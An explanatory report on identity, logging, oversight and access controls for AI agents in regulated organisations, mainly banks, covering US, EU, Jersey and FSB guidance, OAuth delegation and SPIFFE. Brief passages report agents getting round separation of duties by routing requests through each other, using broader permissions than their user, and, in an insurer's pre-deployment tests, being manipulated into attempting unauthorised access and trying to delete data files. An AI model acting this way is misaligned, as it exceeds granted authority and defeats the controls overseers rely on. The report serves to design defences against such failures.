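# Identity, logging, oversight and source traceability for AI systems in regulated organisations

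## What controls do regulated organisations place on human work?

A regulated organisation is supervised by a public authority or professional regulator that can demand evidence of how it did its work. Such organisations include banks, hospitals, drug makers, law firms and government agencies. They apply controls to their employees' work, meaning rules, procedures and technical mechanisms that prevent, detect or correct failures. They have begun to use AI systems for some of this work. Many of their controls depend on assumptions about the worker that hardly needed stating when every worker was a person, but that an AI system may not meet.

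Bank lending is a useful example because supervisors have written down in detail how a bank should decide on a loan. The main international text is *General credit risk management* (2026) from the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries. The Committee's advice is old and fairly settled. Its *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) updated a text first published 25 years earlier.

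### A loan decided by people

Suppose a furniture maker asks its bank for 400,000 euros to buy machinery. An analyst in the lending department collects the company's accounts, works out whether it can repay the loan and writes a proposal. A credit officer in a second department approves or refuses the proposal. If the officer approves it, someone in a third department pays out the money.

The analyst logs in to an account that only they use, and whatever they open, type or change is recorded in the bank's systems under their name. The account prevents little by itself, but it establishes who is responsible. The Basel Committee wants every approval to leave an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and on what basis. It wants the trail to identify both the people who gave input and the people who decided. This works only if each account name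 always refers to the same one person.

The account gives access to only part of the bank's systems. The analyst can read the files of business customers and write proposals, but can't release a payment or change a credit limit. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access that the current task needs. Banks commonly attach permissions to a role such as "credit analyst", and in finer schemes permissions also depend on the time of day or a document's classification. The control catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, pairs least privilege with a periodic review of permissions, because people's needs change. These preventive controls depend on a job description, because somebody has to know in advance what a credit analyst needs. They also rely on the limits of human speed, because even an analyst who can open far more customer files than the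 job requires can read only so many in a day.

An analyst who proposes a loan can't also approve it. Under this control, called separation of duties, the bank divides a piece of work so that no one person can complete it alone. The Basel Committee lets banks choose between one officer's signature, two signatures and a committee, provided that the approvers' authority matches their expertise. Staff who wire out funds or enter limits into the computer should report to managers outside both the sales and the approval side. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A dishonest analyst needs an accomplice, and looking for one is dangerous. The approver may also catch honest mistakes, so the control detects problems as well as preventing them.

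A cruder control with a similar aim appears in *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Staff in sensitive positions must be absent for two consecutive weeks each year, so that a colleague does their job and may discover anything they were hiding. Both controls rely on the second person having their own judgement and a career to lose.

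The analyst and the officer both work from the bank's credit policy, which covers matters such as target markets, pricing, limits, approval authorities and how to handle exceptions. The board reviews the significant policies at least once a year. If the bank tightens its rules for manufacturers in June, a proposal the analyst writes in July from the old version is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. Using the current policy prevents this error, and later reviewers can check the proposal against it. The bank relies on the analyst to notice the announcement of a change and to ask someone when two versions seem to conflict.

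The papers go into a credit file, usually under a case identifier, a reference number that links the steps of one piece of work. The Basel Committee lists financial statements, analyses, rating documents, internal memoranda, reference letters and appraisals among the file's contents, and asks for enough information to track the decisions and the history of the loan. The file lets the bank detect errors and assign responsibility long afterwards. It is never complete, since it holds the analyst's conclusion but probably not the twenty minutes they spent wondering about an odd invoice. Banks can tolerate such gaps because the analyst is usually still available to explain them.

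Later, other people inspect the work. A credit review team outside the lending business examines individual loans and checks the risk ratings. Internal audit tests whether staff followed the policy and whether the right people authorised the loans. The OCC's *Internal and External Audits* (2016) describes lending staff as the first line of defence, independent risk managers as the second and internal audit as the third. Examiners from the OCC, the supervisor, assess the audit function in every supervisory cycle and do their own verification where they find cause for concern. These checks all detect problems after the fact, and many rely on samples, which are informative only if the analyst handled the other loans in much the same way.

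None of these controls requires an exceptional employee. The OCC handbook assumes that well-trained people with the best intentions can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". These controls require employees whom a manager can question and, if necessary, discipline. The Basel Committee wants staff to be accountable for complying with policy, and warns against pay that rewards them for exceeding limits. Much of an audit trail's effect comes from analysts knowing that their names are in it.

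### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write. It builds a reply to an input by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Engineers use the word "inference" for running a trained model. The model doesn't contain the bank's credit policy or the furniture maker's accounts, so someone has to supply them. An outside company often runs the model and updates it on its own schedule.

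One way to supply a model with documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software finds passages close in meaning to the question and the model writes its answer from them. According to *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), many company systems start out selecting text only by its similarity to the question, without checking whether the user may see it or use it for that purpose.

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through other software, with limited human supervision. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, for something such as a customer's repayment history. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The agent can therefore do only what the connected software permits. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes lending systems in which an agent retrieves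 an applicant's file, prices the risk and issues the credit terms. Several agents may share this job, each passing its output to the next. Changing their order or what each one receives can change a bank's lending decisions, even if the model stays the same.

### An AI system at the analyst's desk

If an agent takes over the analyst's job, the personal account no longer identifies a single lasting worker, whether the agent's instances (separate running copies) use their own credentials or authority passed on by an employee. The bank's software can start an instance for one application and end it minutes later, and hundreds of instances may run at once under one account.

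Splitting the work among several agents makes this harder, because each agent's log can be complete without the logs together forming one audit trail. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this ordinary problem with a hypothetical mortgage that four agents process, each logging to its own database in its own format. Six months after the approval, an investigator from the US consumer finance regulator asks for the reasons. The first agent's record contains a credit score and a recommendation to proceed to income verification, but it doesn't show whether that verification took place.

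Limits on access carry over better to AI agents, since software can enforce them on programs as well as people, and NIST's definition of least privilege already covers processes that act for a user. But the access an agent needs is hard to list in advance when it chooses its own steps, so developers are tempted to give it too much. Sure gives the example of a customer-support agent that calls a tool with broader permissions than the employee it is working for.

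When an agent does the work, human speed also no longer limits the damage from a mistake. If an analyst who completes three proposals a day misreads the policy and a colleague notices after five working days, 15 proposals need redoing. An agent that handles 3,000 a day would leave 15,000 to redo, and the colleague would still read at the same speed.

Separation of duties can fail less visibly. According to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), it works "because a human cannot approve their own request", but agents can get round the rule by routing requests through each other. The bank then formally has a preparer and an approver, but if both are instances of one model, they may well miss the same errors, and neither is deterred by the risk of damaging its career.

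The agent in Sure's scenario retrieves a superseded policy and follows it. Searching by similarity of meaning doesn't favour the current version, because last year's policy covers the same subject in nearly the same words. An employee might remember the announcement in June, but the agent has only what the search returns, so it can follow the old policy unless the bank controls which documents the search can reach.

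The retained record also matters more with AI systems, because the same input need not produce the same output. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) explains that small numerical effects and the way a server groups requests into batches can alter a reply, even with settings that should remove chance. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. When the models were set to always pick the most likely next piece of text, two small ones produced identical output in all runs. The largest did so in only 12.5 percent of runs, though with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be between 3.5 and 36 percent.

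For an agent, the steps taken matter as well as the decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed tests in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled 50 made-up data problems three times each. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. An auditor who compared only the decisions in that case would have seen no difference between the runs. The 84 percent figure may also overstate the agent's consistency, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the output.

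The most repeatable model isn't necessarily the best choice for a bank. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the highly repeatable small models in this line of experiments were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time. Han likewise found that a system could be perfectly reproducible on real credit applications even though it had lost the ability to tell one case from another.

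People also vary, and a bank can't rerun an analyst's decision from last March, but it can ask the analyst about it. A bank can rerun a conventional scoring model but can't ask it to explain a decision. With an agent that runs on a supplier's model, the bank may be able to do neither. In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the new model can't reproduce the old refusal or use the new model's explanation to account for it. Asking the supplier for a fixed version helps, but according to Han it doesn't preserve the whole environment in which the model ran.

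Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for asking the analyst. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compares the reasons that several small models gave for refusing real US mortgage applications with the reasons the lenders had recorded. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), the average match was between 0.21 and 0.40. This shows that a plausible list of reasons, written afterwards by a model that can see the application, is weak evidence of why a lender refused it. It doesn't prove that the models misreported their own workings.

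The glossary to the Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) defines auditability as being able to reconstruct what happened, and explainability as understanding why the system reached its result. A bank needs both, and the analyst used to help with them. The analyst also bore consequences, which an agent can't. The Commission holds the firm accountable for the outcome whatever technology it uses, so the firm still has to decide which of its people answers for the agent's work.

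### Drafting, answering and acting

How much this matters depends on what the bank lets the system do. In the mildest use, the system summarises the furniture maker's accounts and drafts the proposal, and the analyst corrects the draft and puts their name to it. Most of the old controls still apply, because a known employee adopts the text before it has any effect, but the bank relies heavily on how carefully the analyst reads it. Mandl and colleagues point out that variation in a model's output may have no immediate effect on a process while the output remains a proposal. For this kind of use, *AI governance in practice*, by the law firm Bristows, concentrates on training, permitted uses, data handling and output review.

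When an AI system answers staff or customers directly, no one else checks the reply before they act on it. For example, a branch employee might ask whether the policy allows loans to firms less than two years old, or a borrower might ask what early repayment would cost. The organisation therefore has to control in advance which documents the system can draw from and who may see them, and check samples of the answers afterwards. The Jersey Financial Services Commission recommends telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system, and expects the same accuracy and fairness whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

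Acting in other systems is the most demanding use, because the agent itself enters the credit limit, sends the refusal or releases the money, and a mistake takes effect before anyone reads the output. For AI that works inside live processes, Bristows adds permissions, approval gates, monitoring, logging and escalation to the list. Han divides the range of uses more finely. A credit system may retrieve data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve, refuse and price loans by itself. The same model can do all four, and the bank must keep more evidence at each step.

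The name a bank gives its AI system is a poor guide to how the bank uses it. If a credit officer has 200 AI-written proposals to approve in one morning and signs them unread, a system the bank calls a drafting tool is in effect deciding the loans.

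## Do existing rules already cover AI systems?

Regulators have taken two approaches to work done by AI systems. Technology-neutral rules attach duties to an activity, such as lending, and the organisation must meet them whether a person, a formula or an agent does the work. For example, a lender that must tell applicants why it refused them has to do so however it reached the decision. AI-specific rules add duties that depend mainly on what an AI system is for and who built it. US bank supervisors have chosen technology-neutral rules. The European Union has passed an AI-specific law, although it also relies on existing rules for part of what banks do.

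### US bank supervision in 2026

US banks used to manage the risks of their statistical models, such as credit-scoring formulas, under guidance from 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 26-2. The OCC sent the same guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, and withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

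The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The agencies recommend that a bank validate such a model, generally before its first use, and later compare its estimates with what happened. They also want the model to be challenged by independent experts who have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These checks should be more rigorous the more the model matters to the bank's decisions.

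A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls over any system the guidance doesn't cover.

A single loan can involve systems on both sides of this boundary. Suppose a conventional scoring model estimates how likely the furniture maker is to default, an agent reads the accounts and writes the proposal, and a program with fixed rules pays out the money. The guidance covers the scoring model, which is the component banks have understood for longest. It excludes the agent as too new and the payment program because no statistical theory underlies it.

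Even for the scoring model, the guidance isn't binding. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomed the removal of a framework that didn't fit language models, but objected that the agencies had put nothing in its place even though examiners would still ask questions. It also recalled that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule in substance. Banks therefore had some reason to treat the new guidance as more than advice. The agencies said in April that they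 would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is confusing because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, while the OCC uses the term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order for the new usage. The definition covers even a bank's ordinary fraud-detection model, though the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

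The framework is a guide for bank examiners. The OCC groups its 16 components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives enough detail to see what the components would mean for the agent at the analyst's desk.

Under purpose, the bank might record before deployment what the agent is for, what it isn't for, who or what may start it, which data it may read and when a person must step in. Under risk, the bank considers what happens if the agent is wrong and whether anyone can reverse the mistake. Control covers measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human review and cybersecurity. The bank can treat each of the agent's extra permissions as another opening for an attacker. Under oversight, the bank decides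 who monitors the agent and who answers for it. Under resilience, the bank plans how to contain a failure and keep lending, and it may also need to plan for outside agents that contact it through its customer channels. Under assurance, the bank gathers evidence from testing, documentation and audit that the other controls still work.

The strength of the controls should depend on the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

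The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the agent misjudges the furniture maker's accounts, the bank has a credit risk. An unauthorised payment is an operational risk, and a discriminatory refusal is a compliance risk. The departments that already manage these risks stay responsible for them, and the bank needn't define a separate "risk appetite" for AI (the amount of AI risk its board will accept).

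This is sensible, but it creates a difficulty when several departments use the same model. If lending, payments and customer service all rely on one supplier's model, a faulty update could cause problems in all three, and each department would see only its own. For conventional models, SR 26-2 recommends assessing risk in aggregate, including the risk from shared data and assumptions. The November framework may help a bank trace how a problem spreads, but the OCC says banks are not required to add up the risks.

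The framework is even less binding than the April guidance. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably do so anyway, since they typically comply closely with such guidance, according to the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). They also have an obvious interest in knowing what their examiners will be reading. The OCC also applied one of the controls to itself. It disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

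### Brokers, Jersey and the Financial Stability Board

Other financial supervisors have taken similar positions. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, holds that its rules are technology-neutral and continue to apply when a firm uses generative AI. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an AI agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or take so many steps that the firm can't trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require a person's approval, how to track its actions and how to restrict its behaviour. These are suggestions for meeting existing duties, such as the duty to supervise the business.

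The Jersey Financial Services Commission likewise created no new requirements in July 2026, but its guidance is more concrete. A firm should keep a register of the AI uses that matter to its customers or regulated work, recording each system's purpose, the type of AI in plain terms, the main data, the person responsible and a risk rating. The rating depends on factors such as the effect on customers, how independently the system acts and how easily the firm can undo a mistake. For a low-impact tool, an owner, basic checks, a test and a periodic review may be enough.

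In one of the Commission's short scenarios, a firm uses generative AI to draft the narrative parts of a report to its regulator. This may be appropriate if the figures and factual statements come from approved internal data, staff check the draft against that data, and the firm records who signed it off. In another, an outside AI service that reads new customers' documents goes down, and the firm keeps accepting customers without noticing that nothing is checking their documents for warning signs. The Commission's suggested remedies include pausing intake or returning to manual review.

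Jersey's guidance and SR 26-2 have nearly opposite scopes. SR 26-2 covers statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI. In Jersey, the Commission excludes established statistical models that existing regimes cover, such as insurers' solvency models, and asks for stronger controls over agents. Both documents start from the same technology-neutral principle, so a firm operating in both places can't tell from the principle alone which systems each one covers in detail.

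The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities internationally. In June, it published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), with 12 practices that the FSB calls a menu. The final version followed on 15 October. Four practices concern the whole organisation, including the role of its board and clear accountability. The other eight concern individual uses of AI, from the initial risk assessment to human oversight and dependence on suppliers.

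According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final report adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. It also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before deployment, which supports testing what an agent can do as well as what it writes.

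The FSB's 12 practices aren't an international standard, and adopting them doesn't exempt a firm from local law. They will probably influence firms through national supervisors. Skadden, a law firm, predicts this in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) and advises firms to compare their governance with the practices. Skadden sells advice on such matters, but its prediction is plausible because national authorities take part in the FSB's work.

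### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its detailed duties only to uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, pricing their life and health insurance, screening job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits and helping judges research the law. AI can also be high-risk when it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

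The list's credit entry covers only "natural persons", so it excludes an agent that assesses the furniture maker's company but includes one that assesses the owner's application for a personal mortgage. Legal research software is on the list when a court uses it to help decide cases, but not when a law firm uses it to advise a client. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task within a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles individuals.

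The Act divides the duties between provider and deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must reduce its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and the means for human oversight, and show that the system meets the requirements. The deployer uses the system in its own work and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. Before using the system to score individuals, a lender must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

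A bank can become a provider without selling any software. It is a provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, or if it scores personal loan applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that was not supplied for credit decisions. In the second case, the bank takes on a provider's heavier duties because it changed the chatbot's purpose, and it may lack the technical information to meet them.

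The EU AI Act also builds on existing supervision of banks. A bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial institutions thereby meets the deployer's duty to monitor and most of the provider's duty to run a quality management system. In this respect, the EU and US approaches are more similar than their reputations suggest.

They differ more in timing. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European bank that scores personal loans with AI in December 2026 therefore does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, although banking, consumer credit and data protection law already apply. Outside the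 public sector, a system in use before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly.

### Drug manufacturing and health care

Drug makers and hospitals have long had rules much like those in the banking documents. In the EU, Annex 11 to the guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Only a Qualified Person, a named professional legally responsible for the batch, may certify it for release, and the software must record who did so. This is similar to the bank's rule that only an authorised credit officer may approve a loan.

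In July 2025 the European Commission published a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI for consultation. The draft Annex 22 allows AI in critical manufacturing applications only if the model doesn't keep learning during use and always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not perform critical tasks, and in other tasks a qualified person remains responsible for checking the output. SR 26-2 leaves generative AI out of its scope, so a US bank may use a language model for an important decision but must work out the controls itself, whereas a drug maker under the draft Annex 22 would have to keep language models out of such decisions.

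US hospitals and health insurers follow the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA. The rule, which dates from 2003, requires a unique identifier for each user and a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule allows access only to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". This wording already covers an agent that reads patient files, because the agent is a software program. But the rule doesn't explain how to tell apart hundreds of instances of an agent that share one account.

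Across these sectors, an organisation must know who acted, limit what they can access, keep a record and name a person who is responsible for the result. The rules differ in how much they leave to the organisation's judgement. Drug makers have the least freedom, perhaps because a contaminated batch can harm many patients before anyone notices.

### What will satisfy an examiner?

Under technology-neutral rules, a bank can know that a duty applies to its AI agent but not what evidence to keep. If an agent pays a refund that nobody authorised, for example, the bank's existing duty to control payments plainly applies. But an examiner might accept a list of the agent's permissions, ask for test results, or expect a person to have approved each refund.

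The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* raised this problem with the FSB. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, since its response cites its own set of controls. The company found the FSB's draft practices clear as principles but asked for examples of the evidence needed for a high-risk use. For the refund, it suggested settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay, records of the tool calls, and a test in which someone tries to make the agent act without authority. The bank would also record the test results, the remaining risk and the conditions on which it approved the agent.

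The company also asked the FSB to define a "material change" and say that such a change should lead firms to reassess the affected controls. Its reason was that a new model version, an extra tool or a higher payment limit can each make earlier test results irrelevant. Without a definition, each firm has to decide how much to retest when its supplier updates the model, and may learn only at the next examination that its supervisor disagrees.

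The OCC's framework gives banks a better idea of what examiners might ask. Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do, so ignoring them breaks no rule. Even a bank that documents every one has no guarantee that its examiner will be satisfied.

Defenders of technology-neutral rules reasonably reply that a compulsory list of evidence would fit only the systems in use when it was written. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, and an agency can revise a guide far faster than a legislature can amend a law. Banks are also used to some discretion, for instance in how they approve loans. But this argument is stronger against compulsory lists than against examples. Jersey's scenarios show that a supervisor can describe acceptable practice for a particular use without requiring every firm to copy it.

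### Can AI-specific rules keep up?

The AI Act shows how slowly specific rules can arrive. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Annex III duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Commission proposed the latest delay because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

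The Act doesn't mention agents by name, but its definition of an AI system covers them because it allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Classifying them is harder, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended. A credit-scoring system has an obvious purpose, but a general office agent can do whatever its connected software permits, and an employee may give it a task the Act lists as high-risk without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

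A rule that begins by defining AI can also miss risky systems that fall outside its definition. The OCC thinks a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting assistant, because it can move money. Yet if that agent runs only on rules that people wrote, it isn't an AI system under the Act or a model under SR 26-2.

Supporters of the Act can answer part of this. Annex III lists uses, so a new kind of AI that scores loan applicants is covered without an amendment, and the Commission can add uses to the list. The duties will also be binding, and companies that ignore them can be fined, whereas none of the 2026 financial guidance can be enforced by itself.

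The best argument for AI-specific law is that a bank supervisor's rules mainly bind the bank, while the company that built a model holds much of the evidence about it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in SR 26-2 that a vendor may not give a bank the underlying code, data or methodology, but still holds the bank responsible for managing the risk. A very large bank can negotiate for more information, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. The AI Act addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to document it and give deployers the information they need to use it properly.

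That help applies only to systems on the high-risk list. The furniture maker's bank couldn't use the high-risk rules to demand anything from its supplier, because the borrower is a company. The bank would have to get the information by contract, as a US bank does.

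## Under whose identity does an AI system act?

Under rules in banking, health care and drug manufacturing, an organisation should know who did a piece of work. When an AI agent does the work, what the organisation can know depends largely on which account the agent uses.

Suppose the analyst handling the furniture maker's loan asks an agent to summarise the company's finances. The bank's document system contains three relevant files. File 1 holds the furniture maker's accounts. File 2 holds the accounts of a rival joinery, another of the analyst's customers. File 3 holds the fraud team's notes on the furniture maker, which lending staff may not read. The agent needs only File 1, but it may be able to open the others.

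### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it use the analyst's own login. The agent can then open Files 1 and 2 and do anything else the analyst may do, such as submit a proposal. The log shows only that the analyst opened a file. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, says that systems often record an agent's actions exactly as they would record the user's own. An analyst can therefore be unfairly blamed when the agent opens File 2 by mistake, and a dishonest analyst can blame the agent for something they did themselves.

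The bank can instead use a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Several programs often share one account. The log then shows that an account such as "lending-service" opened File 1, so an investigator knows that software did it, but not which program or for which employee. A shared account also needs the combined permissions of every program that uses it. If the fraud team's software is one of them, the agent can open all three files, including the one the analyst is not allowed to read.

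In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity, and the analyst delegates authority to it for the task. The log shows that the credit agent opened File 1 on the analyst's behalf, and the bank can keep the agent out of the other two files. This arrangement is the best for accountability, but it takes the most work. The bank has to issue the agent a credential, decide whom it may act for, and adapt its systems to handle two names instead of one.

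*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat AI agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret that gives a program access to a service, so sharing one has much the same effect as sharing a service account.

### How an analyst delegates authority

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets a program reach someone's data without knowing their password. The program instead presents a token, a piece of data that an authorisation server issues and that expires after a set time. An extension called token exchange, published in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The extension predates today's agents but suits them fairly well.

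The text that defines it, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the agent impersonates the analyst, the document system can't tell the two apart. If the analyst delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity and the system can see that it is acting for someone else. Delegation could work like this at the bank:

1. The analyst signs in and receives a token that identifies them.
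2. The agent proves its own identity and receives a separate token.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorisation server and requests permission to read documents about the furniture maker in the document system.
4. The server checks both tokens and the bank's policy on whether this agent may act for this analyst. The analyst's token can contain an entry, "may_act", that identifies a permitted agent.
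5. The server issues a new token for the document system. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.
6. The agent presents the new token to the document system, which checks it and records both names.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "analyst-114",
  "act":   { "sub": "credit-agent" },
  "aud":   "document-system",
  "scope": "furniture-maker:read",
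  "exp":   1796292000
}
```

The "sub" entry identifies the analyst, and "act" identifies the agent acting for them. The "aud" entry restricts the token to one system, and "scope" restricts what the agent may do there. The "exp" entry is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 3 December 2026. The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't widen the scope or move the expiry time later without invalidating the signature.

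A bank can follow the token exchange standard and still lose track of which agent acted, because the request doesn't have to include the agent's own token and the server may issue a token that identifies only the analyst. When a bank says it uses token exchange, an examiner should therefore ask to see a token and check whether it identifies the agent.

Cancelling authority is also harder than granting it. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the bank suspends the analyst at 9:30, a token the agent obtained earlier may keep working until 10:00 unless the bank has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a great deal in a few minutes.

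Very short-lived tokens don't suit every task. One of South's examples is an agent that spends weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee. It needs its own durable identity because the manager who started the task won't stay logged in. If the agent reaches a step that needs approval, such as an unusually large signing bonus, an existing OpenID standard lets the server send a request to the right person's phone while the agent continues with other work.

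### Which files can the agent open?

With delegation in place, the bank can apply a simple rule:

**effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task scope**

The symbol ∩ means "intersection", so the agent may do only what all three allow. In the example, the agent's own rights cover all three files because the fraud team also uses the agent. The task covers documents about the furniture maker.

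| File | Analyst may read it | Agent may read it | Task covers it | Agent can open it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Furniture maker's accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Rival joinery's accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Fraud team's notes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent's own rights matter when the analyst has permissions the agent lacks. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to correct a figure in File 1. The analyst is allowed to edit the file, and the task now includes editing, but if the bank has given the agent read-only access, the document system should block the edit.

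The OAuth token supplies the two names and the scope, but other software has to look up what each party may do and calculate this intersection. South recommends a gateway that intercepts each request and a central service that decides whether to allow it. Keeping the decision outside the language model is important, because persuasive text can change what a model does without affecting a permissions table.

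Task scope is the hardest of the three to define, because the analyst types a sentence rather than a list of permissions. South suggests using AI to translate that sentence into formal rules, which ordinary software would then enforce. The translation can be wrong, but a person can check it before the agent starts reading documents.

The rule also needs adjusting when several people will see the answer. In another of South's examples, a chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data but most of the channel's members are not, so an agent that relies on the officer's rights can reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. A safe answer would draw only on what every reader is allowed to see. South found no standard method for enforcing this. The same problem affects document search, where permissions have to apply before the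 model sees a passage.

### How does a program prove its identity?

Delegation only works if the agent can prove its identity. If a developer stores a password or API key alongside the program, anyone who copies that secret can pose as the agent, perhaps for months. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that replaces stored secrets with credentials that expire quickly.

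The SPIFFE documentation defines a "workload" as a piece of software that runs in a particular configuration for a single purpose. Each workload has an ID that combines a trust domain, such as the bank or one of its departments, with the workload's own name, such as "lending/credit-agent".

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, software that implements the standard, issues credentials. An administrator first registers the conditions that a program must meet. A SPIRE component on each machine then proves the machine's identity to a central server, for instance with a document from the cloud provider. When a program requests a credential, the component gets information about it from the operating system, rather than relying on the program's own description, and compares this information with the registered conditions. If they match, the program receives a certificate and a private key.

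The conditions for getting a credential can be specific. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments service that must run on a particular group of machines, in a particular part of the system, under a particular account and from a particular software image. A different program on the same machine couldn't get the credential simply by requesting it.

Credentials last one hour by default, and SPIRE replaces them automatically, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. An administrator can stop the renewals by removing the workload's registration. The interface that delivers credentials to programs can also send them SPIFFE revocation updates, which they need to reject another program's certificate before it expires.

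SPIFFE covers only authentication, establishing who is calling. Vega states explicitly that SPIFFE doesn't decide what the caller may do. It also doesn't necessarily distinguish between the hundreds of instances of an agent a bank may be running, because one workload can have many instances that perform the same task. To find the instance that handled the furniture maker's loan, the bank would also have to record an instance number or case identifier.

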